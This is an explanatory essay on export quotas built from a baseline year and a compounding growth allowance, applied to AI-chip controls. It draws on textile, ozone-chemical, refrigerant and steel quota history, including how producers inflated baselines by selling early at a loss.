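# Baseline-Year Quotas with Growth Allowances as a Way to Cap Exports of Controlled Technology

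## What a baseline-year quota is and why governments use one

A baseline-year quota limits exports of a good to the volume shipped in some past period (the baseline), raised by a set percentage each year (the growth allowance). Governments have applied such limits, or similar ones, to textiles, cars and steel. For ozone-depleting chemicals, the limits instead fell from the baseline towards zero. American officials also included per-country quotas on advanced AI chips in a rule of January 2025 but never enforced them. The law firm Perkins Coie described these quotas in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

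Importing countries used these quotas on textiles, cars and steel to protect their own producers from competition. A government that caps exports of strategic technology wants to stop a foreign state from accumulating something it could put to military use. Both kinds of quota are calculated the same way, but one that protected a steel industry well might do little to slow a military buildup.

### The formula

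The limit in any year is:

Q(t) = Q(0) × (1 + g)^t

Q(t) is the largest quantity exporters may ship in year t. Q(0) is the baseline, g is the growth allowance written as a decimal, and t is the number of years since the baseline.

Suppose a country's firms shipped 100,000 machines to a foreign buyer in the baseline year, and the government sets the annual growth allowance, g, at 10%. The limit is 110,000 machines in year 1, 121,000 in year 2 and 133,100 in year 3. Because each increase builds on the last, the limit doubles in a little over seven years and reaches 259,374 by year 10. If g were zero, the limit would stay at 100,000.

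The formula limits exports per year, so it is a flow cap. A stock cap would limit the total installed at any time. In the example, a buyer who takes the full quota in years 1 to 5 receives 671,561 machines, although the yearly limit has risen by only 61%. If the machines last, the buyer's stock grows much faster than the limit.

### Fixing the quantity or fixing the price

A ban is a quota of zero. It is easier to police in one respect, because any new machine an inspector finds in the buyer's country must have got there illegally, whereas under a quota a smuggled machine looks just like a lawful one. It is uncertain whether a buyer with no legal supply will do without, smuggle, or build its own industry.

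With a tariff, the government adds a charge to each unit and lets buyers decide how many they still want, while a quota fixes the number of units and lets scarcity push up the price. Pizer (1997) described the same trade-off for pollution in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*. A tax fixes the cost of an extra unit of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, and a limit on quantity does the reverse.

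With perfect information the choice would not matter. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the standard treatment of the problem, showed that a planner who knows all the costs and benefits can reach the same result by naming either the right price or the right quantity. The two come apart only when the planner is unsure, and Weitzman derived an expression for which does better:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

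σ² measures how uncertain the planner is about the cost of producing one more unit. The negative term B″ measures how fast the benefit of each extra unit falls as output grows, and the positive term C″ measures how fast its cost rises. Prices work better than quantities when Δ is positive and worse when it is negative. If C″ is 1 and B″ is −3, Δ equals −σ² and the planner should fix the quantity. If C″ is still 1 but B″ is −0.5, Δ is σ²/4 and a price works better.

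To apply this to exports, we can treat restraint as the good and count each machine kept at home as one unit. The benefit is the harm avoided, and the cost is the lost sale. The exporting government usually has a poor idea of what foreign buyers would pay, so a tariff might stop nearly all sales or hardly any. That error is tolerable if every machine adds about the same harm, but if harm rises steeply past some point, the error is dangerous and a quota is safer. Weitzman gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for aircraft would be the efficient way to hire them, but getting too few would be disastrous. He also gave the example of a defence just strong enough to neutralise an opponent's offence.

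Weitzman's comparison needs two qualifications. Prices become more attractive relative to quotas as the number of independent producers rises, because a single price leads those with low costs to produce more, while someone has to divide up a quota. The comparison also assumes that orders stay fixed until planners revise them. If planners could adjust them continuously, the difference between prices and quotas would disappear. A growth allowance set years ahead widens the difference, because mistakes compound. With g at 20% instead of 10%, the limit in year 5 of the example would be 248,832 machines instead of 161,051.

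American officials also face a legal obstacle, because the US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes. The 25% tariff that President Trump put on certain advanced AI chips in January 2026 was therefore a tariff on imports. It falls on chips that enter the United States but are meant for customers elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

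### Licences and thresholds

Most export controls rely on licensing rules rather than tariffs or quotas. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of most commercial goods, including "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military applications. Relatively few of these exports need a licence, and whether one does depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination, end use and end user.

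The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* describes a licence as authority from the agency for an export or another regulated activity. The end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, not a forwarding agent or other middleman. A list of export-control definitions at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock defines end use as a detailed description of how the recipient intends to use the goods.

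Officials who review licences case by case can refuse a weapons laboratory and approve a hospital, a distinction that a simple national quota does not make, but they do not fix the total quantity licensed. Applicants for licences to export AI chips must submit a purchase order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will generally limit the licensed quantity to the amount on that order, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. Each licence therefore has a quantity limit, but the total depends on how many firms apply and how officials decide. The starting presumption affects both. In January 2026 BIS moved some chips bound for China from a "presumption of denial", under which officials expect to refuse, to case-by-case review. In that rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 more applications a year,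 because firms apply more readily when refusal is not the default.

A performance threshold sorts goods by what a single unit can do. For AI chips, the main American measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS added to its controls in 2023. Compute Law Blog gives the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations, and bit length is the size of the numbers the chip handles.

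Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs roughly twice as many operations, so its TPP is about the same. Multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from raising or lowering the score by quoting speed at a different precision.

A threshold does not limit how many units can be exported below it. It also soon loses its usefulness if companies can design products to fall just under it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Nvidia and AMD have made chips for China that fall just under the limits and still support AI development.

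These tools are easy to combine. Under the January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a separate limit. The exporter must also certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. This last condition limits volume, but it has no baseline year, so the ceiling changes with American sales.

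### Why let the limit grow

The case for letting the limit rise, even though the buyer can then accumulate more of the technology, rests on trade and dependence. Exporters keep a customer and the revenue. A buyer with a legal, predictable supply has less reason to pay for a rival industry, and the seller's government could later withdraw that supply.

A buyer's share of the exporter's output can shrink even while its quota grows. Suppose the 100,000 machines in the earlier example were a tenth of the exporter's total output. If output grows by 50% a year and the quota grows by 10%, the buyer's share drops from 10% to about 2% in five years, even though the buyer receives more machines every year. The gap could be wider for AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

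It is disputed whether dependence works as intended. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want looser chip controls, partly to increase Chinese reliance on American firms, while others expect sales to fill gaps in China's own capabilities. The Service also reports the argument that controls push China to make its own chips, but notes that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance and squeezes out foreign firms as domestic ones improve. The disagreement is about what the buyer would do without the quota. A buyer content to import may stay dependent, but one determined to replace imports will use the imported chips until domestic ones are ready.

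Some evidence supports the second reading. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, the Chinese government raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. A quota sets only a maximum, and a foreign government can keep its firms from buying that much. Even buyers who want more than the quota allows must get the rest elsewhere, so a quota low enough to restrict sales still creates some demand for domestic substitutes, though less than a ban would.

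### Computing power as a quantity

A quota on AI chips needs a common unit, because the chips differ too much for a simple count to mean much. Analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The AI 2027 *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, converts chips by total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP.

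Converting chip counts into computing power can change the measured growth considerably. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. Unit volume had risen by about 65% from the previous quarter, but computing power had doubled because a larger share of the chips were more powerful models. For scale, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative capacity of the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the tool came out earlier that year.

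Computing power, or "compute", is needed both to train an AI model and to run it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, through an enormous number of calculations on data. The total amount of calculation is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the hours they run. A developer with a tenth of the chips can in principle do the same training run by taking ten times as long. Running the finished model takes compute for every answer, so the number of chips limits how many people or automated agents can use it at once. The AI 2027 forecast treats processing performance as most directly relevant to training and as a strong proxy for running models too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calls compute a critical ingredient of both.

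The US government's reasoning is similar. In its November 2026 rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that enough computing power lets a country train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

### The assumption that harm rises with quantity

Every quota rests on the assumption that limiting the quantity of a good limits the harm it does. This is plausible for compute, and American officials have written it into rules. A US Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described a since-rescinded exception that let a buyer outside the most restricted countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, which the notice called "well below" the amount needed to train the most advanced models. The November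 2026 rule covers remote access, meaning the use of a data centre's chips over a network. It requires a licence when a data centre will supply companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that to about 750 H100s.

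One of the two figures measures yearly purchases and the other measures access at a data centre, so they can differ without contradicting each other. Both assume that small amounts are tolerable. Both also depend on who holds the chips, since ten buyers who are harmless separately may be a concern if they pool their machines. The November rule deals with pooling by adding together "linked data centers", sites that share work over a network. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, whatever their size, so the officials who wrote it treated harm as depending on use as well as quantity.

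If each extra chip adds about the same harm, a growing quota lets harm grow at a rate the government has chosen. If harm rises sharply once the buyer has a certain number of chips, the growth allowance determines when the buyer may reach that number. In the earlier example, the quota starts from 100,000 machines and grows by 10% a year. If 200,000 machines were enough for some military purpose, the yearly limit would not pass that number until year 8, but the buyer's total imports after the baseline could pass it in year 2.

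For some goods, the quantity exported hardly matters, and a quota would fail with the first lawful shipment. A rival may need only one sample to copy a design, and a file can be copied a million times at almost no cost.

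## Choosing the baseline

The formula multiplies the baseline by the allowed growth to set each later limit. If officials set the baseline 20% too high, every later limit will also be 20% too high, whatever growth allowance they choose.

Officials set a baseline by choosing a period and deciding whose trade records to use. They can use a single year or average several, and they often adjust the result up or down before it becomes the limit. Sellers with no trade in that period need a separate rule.

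### The latest twelve months

The Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which governed much of the world's textile trade from 1974 to 1994, based its limits on the most recent trade figures available. Its legal text is the *Arrangement Regarding International Trade in Textiles* (1973) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. An importing country that believed textile imports were disrupting its market could ask the exporting country to limit its sales. The limit could not be lower than actual trade over the twelve months ending two months before the month of the request, or three months before if the data were late. Trade could be measured from either import or export records, which can disagree because goods that leave one country in December may reach the other in January.

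The rule favoured exporters, because the twelve months usually included the surge that had led to the complaint. Suppose a country's shirt exports jumped from 1 million to 3 million in a year. The importing country could complain, but it could not set the limit below 3 million.

Once an exporter had received the request, though, it had little to gain from rushing out more goods. The baseline period had already closed, and if the talks failed, the importing country could apply the limit to the twelve months starting on the day the request arrived. Anything shipped during the talks would then count against the quota.

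Where a quota already covered the whole period, the calculation used the quota level instead of actual trade, so selling more or less than the quota did not change an exporter's baseline. If abnormal circumstances had given an exporter an especially bad year, officials had to take its record over several years into account, but no similar rule covered unusually good years.

### A past year plus allowances

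The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, started with a single past year as its baseline. *Article 2A*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), caps each country's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at its 1986 level. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports.

The limit on production was looser, since producers could exceed the 1986 level by up to 10% to help meet developing countries' basic domestic needs. Another clause of the *Montreal Protocol* let a country raise its 1986 figure by the output of factories it had already begun building or contracted for. The country had to finish them by the end of 1990, and its consumption could not rise above 0.5 kilograms a person.

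Developing countries got a later baseline. In 1997 the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol set their production baseline at the 1995–1997 average or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. The per-person ceiling limited how much a country could gain by expanding production in those years.

Past volumes are a poor guide to future need when one product is replacing another. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used in most modern air conditioners, warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer. They were replacing an older family of refrigerants called HCFCs. A country that still relied on HCFCs had little HFC use to count, even though it would soon need more. The Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, counted part of each country's HCFC use toward its HFC baseline.

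According to UNEP's *Annex F*, developed countries generally take their average HFC volume for 2011–2013 and add 15% of their HCFC baseline. Developing countries use their average for 2020–2022 or 2024–2026, depending on their group, and add 65%. UNEP's *HFC Phase-Down Timeline* lists 25% for a few countries, including Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. If a country's HFC average and HCFC baseline were both 100 units, its combined baseline would be 115, 125 or 165 units, depending on the percentage.

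### Three-year averages

In 2019 the European Commission put a tariff-rate quota on steel, which meant that imports into the European Union above a certain amount were charged an extra 25% duty. The Commission set that amount at average imports for 2015–2017 plus 5%.

Under EU law, an import quota should in principle match the average of the last three representative years. The Commission argued that this rule did not strictly bind it, because a tariff-rate quota does not block imports. Steel users and importers wanted 10% on top of the average, while European producers expected demand to stay flat. The Commission settled on 5%, noting that imports had recently risen by 4% without causing serious injury to the industry.

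South Korea agreed in 2018 to limit its steel exports to the United States to 70% of their average for the same three years. For every 100 tonnes of past trade, Europe therefore allowed 105 tonnes in duty-free, while the United States capped Korean steel at 70 tonnes. Negotiators can argue at length over which years to use, but the percentage they apply can change the outcome far more.

Averaging several years reduces the effect of one odd year, but it also bases the quota on older trade. If trade grows by 5% a year, a three-year average is about 95% of the last year's volume. Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a three-year average is only 52% of the last year's volume.

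### Sellers with no past sales

A seller with no sales in the baseline period gets a quota of zero, and a percentage growth allowance keeps it at zero.

Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, developing countries entering a new part of the textile market received quotas that did not depend on their earlier sales and that grew faster. Where trade had been nil or negligible, the importing and exporting governments negotiated a reasonable level. Importing countries were also supposed to avoid restricting very small exporters. But GATT members said that special treatment for new entrants should not cause "undue prejudice" to established suppliers. Extra quota for newcomers either raises the total or reduces how much other suppliers can sell.

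Under the European Commission's steel quotas, a country that supplied more than 5% of imports in a product category generally got its own quota, based on its past sales. All other countries shared a "residual" quota, so a new supplier could compete for part of it immediately. The Commission also put some established suppliers in this shared pool because anti-dumping duties, which the EU charges on goods it considers unfairly cheap, had recently cut their sales. These suppliers would probably have left much of a quota based on earlier years unused.

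For a new product, officials can calculate part of the baseline from data on the product it replaces, as the Kigali negotiators did with HCFCs. This works if demand for the old product predicts demand for the new one. It would be harder with a technology that buyers are using for something they could not do before.

India is about to apply a stricter rule to newcomers. In SRF Limited's *Q3 & 9M FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the chairman of the Indian refrigerant maker said that the country's HFC quotas from 2028 would depend on average production in 2024–2026. A company that produced nothing in those years could sell freely in 2027 but would have no quota from 2028.

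An analyst on the call asked about Tanfac Industries, a rival building a plant to make 20,000 tonnes a year of R32, a common HFC. The analyst expected the plant to open in the last quarter of 2026. On SRF's reading of the rules, even if the plant ran at full capacity for that whole quarter, it would make only 5,000 tonnes in the baseline period. Averaged over three years, that is about 1,670 tonnes a year, or 8% of the plant's annual capacity. SRF's chairman declined to comment on Tanfac's plans and suggested asking Tanfac how it understood the rules. SRF benefits if newcomers stay out, and the Indian government will decide the allocation.

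### Shipping early to raise a baseline

Sellers who know in advance which years will count have a reason to sell as much as possible in those years, even at a loss. Chinese refrigerant makers did this on a large scale. Their quotas cover production and domestic use rather than exports alone, but they create the same incentive.

The Kigali Amendment named 2020–2022 as China's baseline years more than three years before they began. *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (China Chemical Reporter, August 2020) described producers speeding up construction of HFC plants to compete for quota. These producers had already seen prices rise sharply when quotas made the previous generation of refrigerants scarce.

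The Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times reported in *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑* (2023) that Juhua, one of the largest producers, sold 45.67% more HFC refrigerant in 2020 than in 2019, while the refrigerant's price fell by 31.91%. Juhua's net profit dropped from 899 million yuan to 95 million. By the end of the baseline period, companies were quoting 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne for R32, which cost about 18,000 yuan to make.

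China was expected to divide its national quota among companies according to their sales, so a company that did not expand while its rivals did would get a smaller share. In March 2022 the China Household Electrical Appliances Association's *电器供应商情* (2022) forecast that the price war would continue through the final baseline year.

Selling at a loss could still make sense. Suppose a company sold one extra tonne in each of the three years and lost 5,000 yuan each time. It would lose 15,000 yuan in total and gain roughly one extra tonne of quota every year until the scheduled cuts began. In January 2026 the chairman of SRF Limited put the Chinese price of R32 at about $7 a kilogram, or roughly 50,000 yuan a tonne. At that price, even if the cost of making R32 had doubled since 2022, the company would earn back nearly all its losses in one year.

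The pandemic also reduced demand in these years, so the race does not explain all of the fall in prices. But weak demand would not explain why producers kept expanding sales at a loss, or why they stopped when they did. Yonghe, another producer, told Securities Times that it had shut down its R32 lines a month or two earlier because its sales so far would probably earn it enough quota. Sanmei, a third, asked why it should keep selling at a loss in 2023, when sales would no longer affect its quota.

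Companies also built far more capacity than they used. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *India* put China's R32 capacity in 2020 at around 272,000 tonnes a year. By the end of 2021 it had reached 499,000 tonnes, according to Securities Times, although the country produced only 244,000 tonnes that year. The growth rate is approximate because the two capacity figures come from different sources. In December 2021 the Chinese government froze new capacity for five of the most widely used HFCs, as the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies notes. R32 capacity then barely changed, reaching 502,000 tonnes by September 2022.

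It is hard to tell how much the race raised China's national baseline, because nobody knows what companies would have sold without it. But the baseline was generous. *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation* (Hu, 2023) gives it as 904 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for domestic use. Actual use in 2023 was 769.4 million tonnes, or 85% of the cap, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. China could therefore increase its use by about 17% under the freeze. Even after the first cut, of 10% in 2029, the limit will be about 814 million tonnes, still above the 2023 level. Some of that room comes from the 65% credit for HCFCs, which would have raised the baseline even if no company had sold at a loss.

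Indian producers have the same incentive in 2026. SRF's chairman told investors that the company had to maximise production that year, the last in India's baseline period. He would not reveal its R32 capacity, because he considered this part of the strategy for creating a baseline.

Governments can prevent sellers from racing to raise their sales for a larger quota by choosing a baseline period that ended before sellers knew it would count. The Montreal Protocol did this in 1987 by using 1986 as its baseline. Averaging several years weakens the incentive if only one of them has yet to end, since an extra tonne sold in one year of three adds only a third of a tonne to the baseline. Averaging does little if sellers learn about all three years beforehand, as they did in China.

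Early shipping would do more damage to a security quota than to one that protects a steel industry. Both limits end up too high, and the steel-importing country also suffers a bad year or two, but a buyer building up its military keeps everything that arrived during the rush. That buyer has its own reason to buy early, because it can stockpile before the limit takes effect.

### Good years and bad years

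A boom can distort a baseline even if nobody is trying to raise it. EU steel imports reached a record 33.4 million tonnes in 2018, 5 million tonnes above the 2015–2017 average, according to SteelOrbis' *EU reduces increase in steel import quotas* (2019).

When the Commission adopted its steel quotas at the end of January 2019, it could have defended either baseline. The year 2018 was the most recent, and a rule like the one for textiles would have selected it. But the Commission had found that falling American imports were already diverting steel to Europe, so 2018 was hardly a normal year. With the same 5% added, the two choices give:

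- 2015–2017 average: 28.4 × 1.05 = 29.8 million tonnes
- 2018 alone: 33.4 × 1.05 = 35.1 million tonnes

The difference is more than 5 million tonnes a year, larger than the 5% adjustment that users and producers were arguing about.

For a fast-growing product, moving the baseline by a single year can matter much more. Suppose exports rise from 100,000 machines one year to 250,000 the next. A government could justify using either figure, since both are real trade volumes. With a growth allowance of 10% a year, a quota starting at 100,000 would take ten years to pass 250,000.

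A recession has the opposite effect and can lock an exporter into a low limit long after demand recovers. The textile rule on abnormal years gave exporters some protection against this. But "abnormal" is a matter of judgement, and each side will prefer the years that suit it.

### Fixed and moving baselines

All these baselines are fixed once the period has closed and officials have the figures. A moving baseline instead sets the quota as a share of current volume elsewhere, such as total sales in the exporter's home market. For example, a US rule limits shipments of some AI chips to China to half the volume shipped to US customers.

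The two kinds of baseline give very different results when a market grows quickly. In the earlier example, the quota grew by 10% a year and the exporter's output by 50%, so the buyer's share fell below its original tenth. The limit in year 5 was 161,051 machines, but it would have been 759,375 if the quota were a tenth of current output.

A moving baseline also falls when the market shrinks. The European Union moved partway towards one when it replaced its steel quotas in 2026. To set the new total in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1384* (2026), lawmakers took imports' share of the EU market in 2013, about 13%, and applied it to the steel the EU used in 2024. The result was 18.3 million tonnes a year, with a 50% duty on anything above it.

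The lawmakers chose 2013 because they considered it the last year before global overcapacity began to distort trade, and 2024 because it was the latest year with complete data. If they had applied the same 13% to the EU's steel use in 2018, the highest of any year from 2013 to 2024, the quota would have been 22.2 million tonnes. A quota fixed at that level would have equalled nearly 16% of the smaller 2024 market.

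The Commission can change the new quota's total as demand and other conditions change, but only between 14.4 million and 22.2 million tonnes, and no change is automatic. This range gives exporters some idea of what to expect. With a fully moving baseline, they would not know their limit until someone had measured the market.

Measuring output takes time, and in a fast-growing market the delay lowers the quota. If officials in the earlier example used the previous year's output, the year 5 limit would be 506,250 machines instead of 759,375.

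A moving baseline removes one reason to ship early, because extra sales to the restricted buyer do not raise the limit. But it gives exporters a reason to inflate the figure that sets the limit. If that figure is domestic sales, an exporter can raise the quota by sending more goods to a domestic warehouse, unless officials check that customers are using them.

For a strategic good, the choice depends on how the harm arises. If a buyer becomes dangerous once it owns a certain amount, a quota set as a share of a booming market could let it reach that amount within a few years. If the danger is that the buyer will catch up with the exporting country, a constant share limits how fast it can do so through imports.

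## Setting the rate of increase

To know whether a quota will restrict trade, officials have to compare it with what buyers would import if there were no limit. An allowance of 6% a year is generous for a product whose sales grow by 3%, but strict if they grow by 20%.

### When a quota binds

A quota binds when it keeps exports below the level they would otherwise reach. If unrestricted demand starts at D(0) and grows at a yearly rate m, the quota as a share of that demand in year t is:

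Q(t) / D(t) = (Q(0) / D(0)) × ((1 + g) / (1 + m))^t

The quota binds while the share is below 1. If g is smaller than m, the share falls and the quota tightens every year, even though the limit is rising. If g is larger than m, the share grows until it passes 1, and from then on the quota has no effect.

Suppose a government sets a quota 20% above current demand, so it restricts no exports at first. If demand then grows by 10% a year and the quota by 6%, the quota starts to restrict exports in year 5. If the quota instead starts at 80% of demand, and demand grows by 3% a year and the quota by 6%, the quota restricts exports at first but stops doing so in year 8.

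Officials cannot observe unrestricted demand while a quota limits exports, but they can observe the fill rate, which is exports as a percentage of the quota. *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA) and the Agreement on Textiles* (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2010) treats a quota as binding if exporters filled more than 90% of it, a threshold the US International Trade Commission also used.

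A full quota shows that the limit is holding exports back but not by how much. The price of an export licence is a better guide, because firms pay more for the right to ship when demand far exceeds the quota. In Chinese data for 1999–2004, a fill rate (the share of the quota used) 10 percentage points higher went with a licence cost about 21% higher, relative to the price of the goods. A low fill rate can also mislead, because part of a binding quota may go unused if the government gives licences to the wrong firms.

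### The 6% rule and its exceptions

The Multi-Fibre Arrangement required an importing country to raise a textile limit by at least 6% for each year it kept the limit in place after the first. The country could choose a lower positive rate, after consulting the exporter, only in exceptional cases. It could do so if there was clear evidence that 6% growth would disrupt the market again, or if it was a small country with very high imports and the growth would damage what the GATT text called "minimum viable production".

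Exporters therefore had a right to growth even when the market shrank, as it did soon after the rule took effect. *The History and Current Status of the Multifiber Arrangement* (Taylor, Cook and Schill, 1978) reports that American textile imports peaked in 1972 at the equivalent of 6.2 billion square yards of cloth, then moved between 3.8 billion and 5.1 billion a year through 1976. A quota that began in 1974 and followed the 6% rule would have risen by about 12% by 1976, while total imports stayed well below their peak. In the European Community, many quotas stood so far above actual trade that imports could surge without reaching them.

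Governments set many of their quotas in bilateral agreements, and by October 1977 the United States had signed them with 18 countries. These agreements were supposed to be more liberal than the general rules, but only "on overall terms", so an importing country could, for example, offer slower growth with a larger starting quota. When governments extended the arrangement in December 1977, they also accepted "jointly agreed reasonable departures" from it.

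Hong Kong's agreement with the United States for 1978 onward raised most limits by 6% a year. But limits rose by 3% for 12 of the 33 product categories that had their own, including cotton shirts, and by 1% for wool products. European limits often rose more slowly, by 3.1% a year for trousers and 1.6% for woven shirts.

The low rates applied to the products that importing countries most wanted to protect, which were often the ones exporters most wanted to sell. An average growth rate can therefore make a set of quotas look looser than it is. American textile quotas grew by an average of 6% a year between 1984 and 2004, according to Brambilla and colleagues, but China's grew by only 1% to 2%. Even a 6% increase doesn't help an exporter who cannot fill the existing quota, and an exporter who could sell several times its quota gains little from a 1% increase.

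### Moving quota between products and years

A fixed yearly limit on each product can leave an exporter with unused quota for trousers and too little for shirts. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement allowed three kinds of adjustment:

- Swing let an exporter raise one product's limit by 7%, or at least 5% in exceptional cases, by giving up the same amount on other products.
- Carry-over let it use quota left over from the previous year.
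- Carry-forward let it borrow from the next year's quota.

Carry-over and carry-forward together could add up to 10% to a limit, and carry-forward could supply at most half of that. An exporter with a limit of 100,000 shirts could thus ship up to 117,000 in one year if it had enough quota to move. This was more than two years of 6% growth would allow, but the increase did not compound, because the next year's limit started from the usual level, less anything the exporter had borrowed. In 1997, for example, Macau borrowed the equivalent of 20,419 square metres of cloth for men's and boys' knit shirts, and its 1998 quota fell by the same amount.

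Importing countries also used these rules to treat some suppliers more strictly than others. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3059/78* (1978) generally allowed 5% for each kind of adjustment and 15% for all three combined. For the most sensitive products from Hong Kong, South Korea, Hungary and Romania, it cut swing to 3.5% and the combined total to 11%. In 1997 the United States let China move 5% between products and 3% between years, but let Bangladesh and Jamaica each move 7% between products and 11% between years.

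China adjusted 92% of its American quotas between 1984 and 2004, whereas Poland adjusted 15%. Exporters with plenty of spare quota had little reason to adjust them.

Because the quotas were due to end on 1 January 2005, exporters had no 2005 quota to borrow from in 2004. The economists Francois and Woerz, whose estimates Brambilla and colleagues report, estimated that China's clothing quotas were equivalent to an export tax of 67% in 2002 and 112% in 2004. The loss of borrowing may have contributed to this increase, but demand may also have grown over those two years.

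Over several years, swing and carry-forward leave the total quota almost unchanged, while carry-over lets exporters use quota that would otherwise expire. Carry-forward poses a further risk in a security quota because the buyer gets the goods a year early. If relations worsen and the government ends exports, there is no later quota from which to deduct them.

### Raising the growth rate itself

In 1995 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) began a ten-year phase-out of the textile quotas. The WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* required importing countries to raise the growth rate of each remaining quota in three stages, by 16%, 25% and 27% of its existing level. A 6% growth rate became 6.96% (6 × 1.16) for the first three years, 8.7% (6.96 × 1.25) for the next four and 11.05% (8.7 × 1.27) for the last three.

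The table applies the rule to quotas that had been growing by 6% and by 1%, with both set at 100 in 1994.

| | 6% before 1995 | 1% before 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, 1995–1997 | 6.96% | 1.16% |
| Growth rate, 1998–2001 | 8.70% | 1.45% |
| Growth rate, 2002–2004 | 11.05% | 1.84% |
| Quota in 1997 | 122.4 | 103.5 |
| Quota in 2001 | 170.8 | 109.7 |
| Quota in 2004 | 234.0 | 115.8 |
| Quota in 2004 at the old rate | 179.1 | 110.5 |

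Over ten years, the faster-growing quota more than doubled and ended 31% higher than it would have under the old rule. The slower-growing one rose by about 16% and ended only 5% higher than it would have. Multiplying the growth rates therefore gave the least extra quota to exporters whose limits had been growing most slowly. Countries that held 1.2% or less of an importer's total quotas moved one stage ahead in the schedule, which helped small suppliers but not large ones with low growth rates.

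The agreement also required importing countries to remove products from the quota system. In 1995 they had to free goods that made up 16% of their 1990 import volume, followed by another 17% in 1998 and 18% in 2002, but they could choose which goods. The United States began with products such as tents and life jackets, which had no quotas. Nearly half the volume, including most of the sensitive products, was left for 2005. Until then, the rising quota growth rates were the main relief for those products.

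China got neither benefit at first because it did not join the WTO until December 2001. The United States had frozen the growth of its quotas in 1994, and even after China joined, the increases were small because they multiplied a low growth rate.

In line with the formula, most quotas in East, Southeast and South Asia outgrew exports, except in China. In East and Southeast Asia outside China, the share of quotas that were binding fell from 60% in 1985 to less than 20% in 2004. In South Asia it fell from 70% in 1995 to 30% in 2004. The share of China's quotas that were binding hardly changed. Faster quota growth was not the only reason for the declines, since South Korea and Taiwan were also moving from clothing into more advanced industries.

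### What happened when the quotas ended

The last textile quotas ended on 1 January 2005. China's textile and clothing exports to the United States rose by 39% in volume that year, and its exports of the goods freed from quotas that day rose by about 270%. Exports of the freed goods whose quotas had been binding rose by 330%. A surge was predictable, because exports of another group of products had risen by 305% when the United States lifted their quotas in 2002.

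In 2004 China's quota for cotton trousers was 2.4 million dozen pairs. In 2005 it shipped 18.4 million dozen, more than seven times as many. At 2% growth a year, the quota would have taken about a century to reach that level, and even at 6%, 35 years. The fill rate had shown that the quota was full, but not how far exports would exceed it.

Prices also fell sharply. *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy* (Harrigan and Barrows, 2009) found that prices of Chinese goods in quota-constrained categories dropped by 38% in 2005, while prices in unconstrained categories changed little. Brambilla and colleagues found a 41% fall where quotas had been binding, but also a 31% fall for other goods released from quotas in 2005. The two studies group products differently, which may partly explain the disagreement. Both found that China shifted towards lower-quality goods once the quotas ended, so the price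 of an identical garment probably fell by less.

China took much of its gain from other exporters. Total American imports of the newly released goods rose by only 14%, and imports from all other countries combined fell by 2%. Sub-Saharan Africa's sales of these goods fell by 16%, although South Asia's rose by 20%. The quotas on China had been protecting many rival exporters as well as American factories.

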